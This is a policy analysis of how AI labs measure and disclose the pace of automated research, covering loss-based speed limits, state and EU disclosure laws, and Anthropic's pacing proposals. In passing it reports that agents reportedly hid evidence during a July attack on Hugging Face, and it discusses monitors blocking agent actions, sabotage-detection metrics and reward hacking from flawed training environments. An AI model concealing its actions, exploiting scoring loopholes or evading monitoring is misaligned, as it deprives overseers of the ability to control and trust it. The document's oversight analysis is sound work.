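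Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, a lab at 0.76 would take about five or six months to reach the range that OpenAI expects to be transformative.

This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast overall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining. Mowshowitz also notes that the test data is limited. He mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the sudden change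 might be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it.

### Why loss appeals to people who want a common limit

Calculating a loss requires only a model and some text. Nobody has to decide whether AI "led" a task, so loss avoids most of the disputes over judges and definitions that affect Anthropic's index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has also remained useful as many benchmarks became too easy. Kaplan adds that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. A lab could therefore see early on that a model was likely to be dangerous.

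Loss also reflects better training methods, which a limit on compute would not account for. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Sam McCandlish's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. If a lab can train a frontier model with that much computing, limiting the size of training runs won't reliably limit its progress.

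Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve, which runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than earlier models and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Outsiders could therefore learn something about unreleased models within weeks, which they could not have done from public benchmarks.

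It also suggests that labs can quickly change their views on what they must keep secret. Nathan Calvin strongly suspects, though he has no inside information, that the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment included its loss figures. If he is right, Anthropic published in December what it had considered too sensitive a month earlier, and the main change in between was that OpenAI had published first.

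Even these two curves are only partly comparable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that each lab measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the curves but not their heights. The reported loss also depends on how a lab divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 300. A lab that divides the page into 300 tokens will report a loss of 1.0 per token, and a lab that divides it into 250 will report 1.2. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this, but wouldn't account for some texts being harder to predict than others. The slopes can mislead too, because a model has less room to improve on a text it already predicts well.

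### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Kaplan's first objection to a limit based on loss is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage lists some examples from his post, with each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
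| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The capability scores can also depend on which lab calculates them. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. Anthropic can include internal tests, and another lab couldn't recalculate the scores without them.

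Open-weight models give a rough idea of how much progress a limit on loss would miss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared models with the same loss and found that their capability still rose 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If this also held at the closed labs, freezing loss would at most halve the pace of progress. The effect might well be smaller, because labs that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. The results were similar whether loss was measured on code, web pages or mixed text, which should make it easier to choose a common test text.

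Kaplan's second objection is that labs could cheat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks a lab could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, with almost no downside. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme case. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test, though the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily notice this trick, but a lab could find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model a little extra training to bring out any ability the lab has hidden.

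The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. The tasks and scores in reinforcement learning come from training environments. If a scoring program has a loophole, training can reward the model for exploiting it. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones helped cause some recent incidents. The objection is serious if labs limit only pretraining, but it would be weaker if they also had to meet a standard for the quality of their training environments.

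All three objections are to a limit based only on loss, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". According to Larsen and colleagues, he had already named four weaknesses of loss himself: it is hard to compare across labs, it doesn't correspond to specific dangers, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. So Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, overstates the disagreement when he sums up Kaplan's answer as saying that the brake wouldn't work.

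Larsen and colleagues raise another problem with most ways of slowing down. A lab that can't train a better model can still discover better methods and save them for later. If the limit ends, or the lab breaks it, the lab could use those methods to catch up very quickly. Someone could also leak or steal them in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like a pacing agreement to also limit research on pretraining methods. They still think a limit on loss alone would be better than nothing, because it would gain time and labs could improve the standard later. This seems right, as long as labs don't treat the first limit as a substitute for further measures.

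Kaplan proposes tracking three other things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This list and the September measurements are only eleven weeks apart, but they overlap loosely. September's coverage figure describes the monitor, not the model's ability to evade it. The September measurements also include a share of tasks rather than a speed-up, and the division of compute, which isn't on Kaplan's list. oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic may want the figures on both lists for different purposes, but it should say which ones it wants other labs to adopt.

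### Fourteen metrics from GovAI and Oxford

In March 2026, six months before Anthropic's post, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the University of Oxford had set out a broader list. The paper is Chan and colleagues' *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, and its 14 metrics fall into four groups according to where the figures come from:

| Source | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; a comparison of people, AI and mixed teams; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misbehavior; yearly reductions in the compute needed for a given result |
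| Surveys | Staff views on how much AI helps; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
| Facts about the company | The number of researchers and spread of their performance; the division of compute; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

Only one of Anthropic's three measurements, the division of compute, is clearly on this list. The number of actions that Anthropic's monitors block is related to subversion incidents, but a blocked action could be a mistake by the agent or a false alarm. The automation index, in the form Anthropic uses, adds to the list because none of the 14 metrics rates every kind of research task on one scale.

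Anthropic has reported some of the other metrics elsewhere, including staff surveys and tests of research ability. The most important gap in its September figures is AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Chan and colleagues propose surveying staff whenever they make such a decision, such as which research to pursue, whether to start a training run or when to release a model. This would show whether the 26% includes any high-stakes decisions. The survey would take little work because a lab makes few of them.

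Another omission is permission lists, which state which actions AI may take by itself and which need a person's approval. They might be the easiest metric to compare. Labs could all answer the same questions, such as whether an agent may start a large training run or change the monitor that watches it, and readers could understand the answers without an index. But practice can differ from the rules. An employee who approves every request within two seconds meets a requirement for human approval while exercising very little judgment.

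The defect rate would help show whether human supervision is working. Chan and colleagues want labs to review AI's code and analyses, count those with defects, and separate the results by how closely people had supervised the work. If closely supervised work had just as many defects as the rest, the supervision wouldn't be achieving much. This metric takes the most effort of those they recommend for tracking oversight. They consider permission lists, surveys on major decisions and records of researchers' time the most feasible to start with, but the September measurements included none of these three.

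Chan and colleagues also advise companies to track whether AI is automating safety research as fast as capabilities research. The 26% figure combines the two. If safety were 16% of the total work, Claude could lead 30% of the capabilities work and only 5% of the safety work, and the combined figure would still be 26%. For anyone who wants safety to keep up, that would be much more worrying than Claude leading 26% of both. OpenAI's September figures don't separate the two either.

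### What a common standard would have to settle

Labs would first need a shared list of tasks. OpenAI has used Epoch AI's list and Anthropic has used its scale, so combining the two is an obvious place to start. Every lab could report the same core tasks and put work that only it does in a separate section. The list would also need examples for each level, detailed enough that two labs would give the same repair job the same rating.

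The standard would then have to specify how much each task counts. Tokens are a bad unit, because a model that writes twice as much to do the same job would double its apparent contribution. Hours of human work would be better, and OpenAI already estimates these for the tasks its researchers give to agents. Labs should report important decisions separately, since they take few hours and would barely affect the total.

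Each lab currently uses its own AI to judge its own work. An outside group could write a few hundred sample cases, have experienced researchers agree on the right level for each, and give the cases to every lab's AI judge. If one judge consistently rated the cases higher than another, readers could allow for the difference. The group would have to keep the cases secret and replace them regularly, or labs could tune their judges to them.

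Dates matter more than they would in most industries. Claude's share rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026, an average of about four percentage points a month. If one lab reported for August and another for November, a 12-point gap might be due entirely to the three-month difference. Labs should therefore measure the same months, and cover a whole quarter so that one unusual week doesn't skew the result.

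The figures should cover every model a lab's researchers use, including unreleased models and models from other companies. Labs should also report when each unreleased model became available to most of their staff, even if they keep its name and design secret. Otherwise a lab could look slow only because it hadn't released its best model. Both published loss curves already include unreleased models, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily claim reporting on them is impossible.

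Finally, someone outside the lab has to check the results. To check the share of work that AI leads, evaluators could draw their own sample of tasks and rate it from the original records. To check loss, they could bring a secret test text and run the model on it at the lab, so the lab wouldn't have to hand over its model. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create a shared test text fairly easily. Disagreements about what counts as cheating would be harder to handle, because someone would need the authority to settle them, and Pachocki's proposal doesn't say who.

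## What must developers already disclose?

Labs could voluntarily adopt a common standard, but only a government could require all of them to use it. Three American states and the European Union already have laws that require AI developers to disclose some information about their most powerful models, and the Trump administration has made voluntary arrangements with the largest labs. None of these laws or arrangements requires a lab to report how fast its research is progressing or how much of that research AI does. Several cover models used only by a lab's own staff, but most of the information disclosed about those models goes to officials or auditors rather than the public.

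| Rule | Which developers? | Does it reach internal use? | Who gets the information? | Does it reveal pace or AI's share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers; duties on internal use only above $500 million in annual revenue | Yes | The public gets frameworks and reports on released models; the state gets confidential risk summaries | No |
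| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much as in California | Yes, in the framework | The public and the state's financial regulator | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Frontier developers above $500 million in annual revenue | Yes | The public, two state offices and an auditor | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties for the most powerful models | Mostly not | Mainly the EU's AI Office | No, but regulators can learn how much compute a model took to train |
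| US executive order of June 2026 | Labs that choose to take part | It gives access before release; the detailed terms are secret | The federal government | Nothing public suggests so |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Yes, it covers training | An auditor and a committee of the company's board | No |

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that they may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

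Under this law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the risk can come from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it. The definition therefore also covers models that a lab hasn't released to customers.

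Under California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), a large developer's framework must also cover internal use. The developer must explain how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk that a model will get around its oversight. Anthropic's second measurement covers a similar subject, but the law requires only a description of the method, not results. A lab could write that automatic monitors watch its agents without saying what share of the agents' actions they check.

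Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that a system card satisfies this duty if it contains the required information. Internal use alone doesn't trigger the report, because the law counts a model as deployed only once people outside the company can use it. If a model had the same dates as Claude Mythos Preview, its developer wouldn't have to publish a report until April, even though staff would have been using the model in March.

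The law may not cover many of the models people would expect it to. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold. If his count includes everything the law counts, they were not legally frontier models, and Anthropic published their system cards voluntarily. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of a larger model, but its duties to report on releases and internal use would apply only to models above the threshold.

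This problem will probably get worse as labs learn to train equally good models with less compute. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the law requires the state's Department of Technology to assess recent developments by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department can recommend a new definition, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

### What does California learn about internal use?

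SB 53's most relevant provision requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" resulting from internal use of their frontier models.

The law doesn't list any figures that the summary must contain. A company decides how to assess the risk, subject to its own framework, then summarizes what it found. If it thinks automated research could lead to a catastrophe, it may well discuss how much AI is speeding up its work. But it could also write only two paragraphs concluding that the risk is low.

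A short summary can leave out a lot. A state official who received only the conclusion of Anthropic's August risk report, that the risk was low, would not know that the company privately estimated the speed-up at just under twofold.

Companies must send the summaries every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that the developer sets the alternative schedule and must communicate it to the office in writing. The state could presumably object that a schedule wasn't reasonable, but the law sets no maximum interval.

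The interval between summaries matters because the work changes quickly. If the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude kept rising at its average rate from February to August 2026, it would grow by about 12 percentage points between quarterly summaries and by almost 50 between yearly ones. Quarterly summaries would still be too infrequent to warn of a sudden change, but they would show a steady trend if companies had to report the same figure each time.

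According to Plural Policy, a service that tracks legislation, companies submit the summaries on internal use confidentially, and the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act, so the public can't use that act to request them. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information on critical safety incidents. The report doesn't have to cover the summaries, so Californians may never get even an industry-wide picture of what they contain.

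There is a reasonable case for this secrecy, since companies would probably be less candid about weaknesses in their monitoring if they expected rivals to read about them. California already has the office, default schedule and legal protection needed for the kind of confidential reporting that Chan and colleagues recommend. But without common definitions or required figures, the office can't easily compare labs, or compare a lab's summary with its previous one.

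SB 53 gives the state one other way to hear about internal problems. According to BillTrack50, another legislative tracker, large developers must let employees report potential dangers anonymously within the company. An engineer who thought agents were working faster than anyone could check them might use this channel. It could reveal something that a company's summary omitted, but only if an employee noticed the problem and was willing to risk reporting it.

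### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, although she thought the bill was too vague. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states now require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. A lab that already complies in California will therefore publish little new information when the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

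New York requires large developers to file a separate disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement gives the company's identity and contact details and, for a closely held company, information about its owners, but it doesn't describe the company's research.

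The department's powers may matter more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad authority to make and enforce rules. A new office within the department could use this authority to specify in detail what companies report, which would be much quicker than passing another law. But its rules have to implement the act, which doesn't mention the pace of research, so a company could challenge a rule that required something like Anthropic's automation index.

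New York also gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The definition of such an incident, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces, includes a catastrophic risk that materializes and a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

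It isn't clear whether the July attack on Hugging Face would have met this definition if the law had been in force. OpenAI's agents hurt no one, so the attack wouldn't count as a loss of control that caused injury. They reportedly hid evidence of their actions, which might count as deception. But lawyers could argue about whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI or its victims, and about whether the attack made a catastrophe materially more likely.

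Smaller failures clearly fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident. Anthropic's monitor blocked over 21,000 decisions in August 2026, and almost none of those could have qualified. Under the incident rules, officials will learn about some of the worst failures of oversight, but not how often agents attempt something dangerous or what share of agents' actions a lab monitors.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains that large developers must regularly send the state's emergency management and homeland security agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours.

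Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring audits. Each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law also sets rules on the access auditors get and on publishing their results, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026).

How much an audit reveals will depend on what the company has promised in its framework. If the company has promised to monitor every action its agents take, an auditor can look for actions the monitors missed, but there is little to test if it has promised only "appropriate" monitoring. Compliance auditors also have no reason to measure the speed of research, because the law doesn't limit it or require companies to report it.

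The audits will also start late. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the audit and framework duties. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 are right, labs will have largely automated their research before the first Illinois audit report.

Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The laws' different deadlines and paperwork matter to the companies that have to comply, but they hardly affect what outsiders can learn about AI research, because none of the three states requires figures on it.

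### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Developers have extra duties for models that pose what the act calls systemic risk, and the act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so it probably covers many Claude models that may be too small for SB 53.

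Under the EU's rules, most of the information goes to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out when comparing them with California's. Developers must prepare technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. For models with systemic risk, they must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The public gets a summary of the training content, which mainly interests people who want to know whether a developer used their work.

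A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on the risks of each model with systemic risk. Like the American frameworks, these documents deal with risks and safeguards. A regulator could learn a good deal from them about a model's dangerous abilities without learning how much of the model's development was led by AI.

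The act is weaker on internal use than the state laws are. Its duties mainly apply to models that a company places on the EU market. The act's introductory text indicates that a model used only for internal processes is not on the market, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A lab could argue that this describes an unreleased model that only helps its researchers. A regulator might reply that the research is essential to the lab's next product. Until this is settled, the act can't be relied on to make labs disclose much about models they keep to themselves.

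The EU rules come closest to Anthropic's third measurement, because the technical documentation must include the computing resources and time used to train the model. But this is a total for one model, while Anthropic reported how it divided a week's research compute. Suppose a lab used 100 units of compute in a year, of which 30 trained a model it released, 64 went to experiments and unreleased models, and 6 to safety research. The documentation would cover only the 30 units, so the AI Office would not learn from it how the lab used the other 70. The public would not see any of these figures.

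### Washington's voluntary arrangements

The federal government has no comparable disclosure law. According to a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026. The order, titled Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (Khan, 2026), led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Much of it concerns cybersecurity. CGTN (2026) reports that it also directed three federal bodies to set up a clearinghouse where the government and industry could find and fix software vulnerabilities together.

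The government presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House in early August. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the companies agreed to it, but the administration did not make it public. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocates asked Trump to release it, objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to models.

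Outsiders therefore have to rely on secondhand accounts. The vendor Enterprise DNA (2026), for example, says that developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted commercial partners. Officials use the time to test whether someone could use the model to find software vulnerabilities.

If that account is right, officials see a powerful model before most of the world does. This shortens the delay that affects public tests, but they still get a nearly finished product. They could learn how good the model is at hacking, but not whether people or AI chose the experiments that produced it.

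The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, reaches further into development. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, though the White House has since listed SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in xAI's place. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks in the two-page document:

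- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a roadmap for the technical controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. Their promise about the board is weaker, as they "will aim to" have the committee meet by the same date, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

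The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet every December deadline without an auditor having checked anything. The accord also creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. A company that missed a deadline would face some embarrassment and might annoy the president, but it would not be fined.

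Still, the accord could improve oversight inside the labs. An auditor can hardly judge whether monitoring works without asking which agents it covers and how much misbehavior it catches, so the auditor might obtain better figures than Anthropic published in September. Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Unlike his proposal, the accord sends the auditor's findings to the company's own board. The reported terms don't require the company to publish them, so the public may learn only that an auditor exists.

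### Which of Anthropic's measurements would a lab have to report?

No current rule would require a lab to report any of the three measurements in the form Anthropic used, though the rules come closer to requiring some than others.

No public rule requires labs to report, even in confidence, the share of their research that AI leads or a substitute for that figure. A lab that considered automated research a catastrophic risk might mention the figure in a summary for California or Illinois. But a lab's summary could have the same conclusion whether AI led 5% or 80% of its research.

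*Oversight of agents.* The state laws require labs to describe how they manage risks from internal use and to report the most serious incidents. Illinois auditors and the accord's auditors may check whether the safeguards work. None of these rules requires a lab to publish its monitoring coverage, its review delay or the number of agent actions it blocks.

The EU can find out how much compute a developer used to train a particular model. But no rule requires a lab to report what share of its compute goes to safety research or to research done by AI.

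A lab could use existing laws to make its own reporting more binding. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If Anthropic promised in its framework to publish the three measurements every quarter, it would risk breaking the law by skipping a quarter after a bad result. It could withdraw the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The Illinois auditors could later check whether it had kept the promise.

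SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban might apply to a false claim that monitors covered all of a lab's agents. It is less likely to apply to an inflated or understated automation share, unless the company used that figure to argue that its models were safe.

The penalty is too small to deter a large company. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have these duties. A lab that broke a promise to report would probably worry more about having to explain publicly why it had stopped.

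## What rules does Anthropic want for other developers, and who objects?

Anthropic thinks existing laws require too little of frontier labs, itself included. In 2026 it put forward a policy framework in June, a draft federal bill that leaked in October, and an outline for legislation in Amodei's essay of 30 November. All three deal mainly with testing models and stopping dangerous ones, and much less with reporting the pace of research.

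| | June framework | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers? | Those that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations *and* either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Developers of models above 10²⁵ calculations | Companies at or near the frontier |
| What would they disclose? | Safety framework, test results, system cards, six-monthly risk reports, serious incidents | Test results and incidents | Risk assessments when a model starts training or internal use; serious incidents |
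| To whom? | Mostly the public; incidents go to a government agency, unredacted reports to an evaluator | The public, at least for test results | Sensitive details go to evaluators or regulators |
| Pace metrics? | No | Apparently not, since Anthropic left out its ideas on pacing | No set list of figures, though its speed limit would need some |

### Why transparency stopped being enough

Until 2026, Anthropic mostly asked governments to require openness from AI developers. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI* (July 2025), it proposed that large developers write and publish a plan for assessing and reducing their models' risks.

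In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why Anthropic had asked for so little. He had feared that a detailed law, written before anyone knew what form the risks would take, would create pointless work and miss the real dangers. Anthropic had already had this problem with its own voluntary safety policies. With a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, the unimportant ones could easily end up taking 95% of the effort. Disclosure would meanwhile produce evidence to base a better law on.

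By June he thought the evidence had arrived, mainly in what Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer security. He now wanted governments to treat frontier models the way the US Federal Aviation Administration treats airplanes. Qualified testers would examine each model, and the government could block or reverse its release if the model wasn't safe enough. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

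Anthropic (2026) turned this into detailed proposals in its Advanced AI Framework, released with the essay. They cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make the other dangers worse. A developer would have to publish an assessment of each risk at least every six months, and include any internal model substantially riskier than the ones it offers customers. It would therefore have to discuss automated research publicly, but would not have to give any figures.

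Some of the framework would be hard to apply without figures. Anthropic suggests that risk reports may need to be more frequent if AI progress accelerates, but following this would require measuring the acceleration. It also wants readers of a report's public version to be able to reach about the same conclusion as they would with all the evidence. Anthropic's August report arguably achieved this for the overall risk but not for the speed-up, since only the private version gave the company's estimate of the speed-up. A rule requiring developers to publish their best estimate would have put that figure in the public version.

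The framework would also give evaluators some of the authority that METR lacks. Every developer would have to engage a qualified independent evaluator, who would read the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, including a view on whether the redactions were appropriate. If the evaluator had too little time or access, a government agency could seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models. The fines would grow with the company's worldwide revenue, whereas California caps its fines at $1 million per violation.

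### The draft bill

Someone gave the press a version of Anthropic's draft bill in mid-October. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, responded in a post, which *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Cimino said the draft put the June framework into legislative language and that Anthropic had shared it with a small number of congressional offices. He said it left out some of what the company wanted, partly because ideas like those in Amodei's September essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy.

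That is a fair reason to leave out a limit on the pace of development, but a weaker reason to leave out figures on that pace. By mid-September Anthropic had taken its three measurements and explained its methods. It also wanted federal standards for disclosing test results and incidents, and Congress could add a few figures on pace to those standards. Anthropic may have written the draft before the measurements were ready, but Cimino said the company planned to revise the text, so it can still add them.

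### Power to stop a training run

Amodei's November outline would give the government power over models much earlier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains that labs would have to assess every frontier model when its training or internal use begins. Mythos Preview would have needed an assessment by March 2026.

Government agencies, or testers they license, could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh calls this close to a license to train and considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay. Amodei wants the agencies to follow a defined process so that they can't make arbitrary or secret decisions.

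In September, Amodei suggested two ways to slow frontier AI development. Governments could limit the compute that labs use for capabilities research, or they could block models that reach a certain level of capability without matching safety and security. He now prefers the second because it rewards a lab for making its models safer. Under that approach, a regulator would mainly need trustworthy tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, so Anthropic's compute measurement is less central than it seemed in September.

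The choice could work against Anthropic, since a ceiling on capability stops the leading lab first. But if the leader also has the best safeguards, it may be the first allowed to go further.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

The newest of the five principles would require a lab to wait before using a newly finished, significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) puts the proposed initial wait at 60 to 90 days, which a qualified regulator could extend. The lab would have that time to evaluate the model and strengthen its safeguards.

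How much this slows a lab depends on how much better the new model is at research, because staff can keep working with the old one. Suppose the next model would take 120 days to build with the old model's help, and the new model makes the same work *s* times as fast. If the lab has to wait *w* days before switching, the project takes:

*w* + (120 − *w*) / *s* days

| Speed with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
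|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 100 days | 102 days | 110 days | 115 days |
| Twice as fast | 60 days | 67 days | 90 days | 105 days |
| 10 times as fast | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |

A 90-day wait adds only 15 days when the new model helps a little. When the new model is ten times as fast, the wait makes the project take almost eight times as long. The rule would therefore slow the runaway progress that Amodei fears much more than ordinary progress. But the rule has a limit, because a lab whose old model could build a successor in 30 days would finish long before the wait was over.

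To enforce the rule, a regulator would need information that outsiders mostly don't have:

- *Which models have to wait.* "Significantly more capable" requires a test and a cutoff. If the cutoff were five points on some index, a lab could train a series of models that each gained four points and never wait at all. The regulator should compare each model with the last one that completed a wait.
- *When the wait begins.* Anthropic counts its own waiting period from the end of training. But a lab can use an unfinished version of a model for research while training continues, so the rule would have to cover those versions too. Evaluators would need the date on which staff first used each one.
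- *What the model is doing.* Anthropic's own wait exempts safety work. A lab that counted every project with some safety benefit as safety work could do a good deal of capabilities research in 90 days.
- *Indirect help.* A new model could write training data or plans for an older model, which would then do the research.

Anthropic's method for sorting compute by purpose is the most useful of the September measurements here. A lab that applied it to one model during that model's waiting period should find almost only safety work. Monitoring coverage would also matter, because work on an unmonitored platform might not appear in the records. The share of research that Claude leads would help least, since the published figure doesn't show which version of Claude did the work.

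### What Anthropic has already done

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone, and presents the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep releasing models. In the example above, a 14-day wait would add about a week if a new model doubled the speed of research. Amodei thinks even a short delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and says Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

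Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists other steps from the essay:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says that no incident prompted this.
- Dozens of technical staff have moved from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are now following, including several of the most senior capabilities leads.
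- The company put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse.

The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, according to Radar Digital, and Anthropic intends to publish updates on the results.

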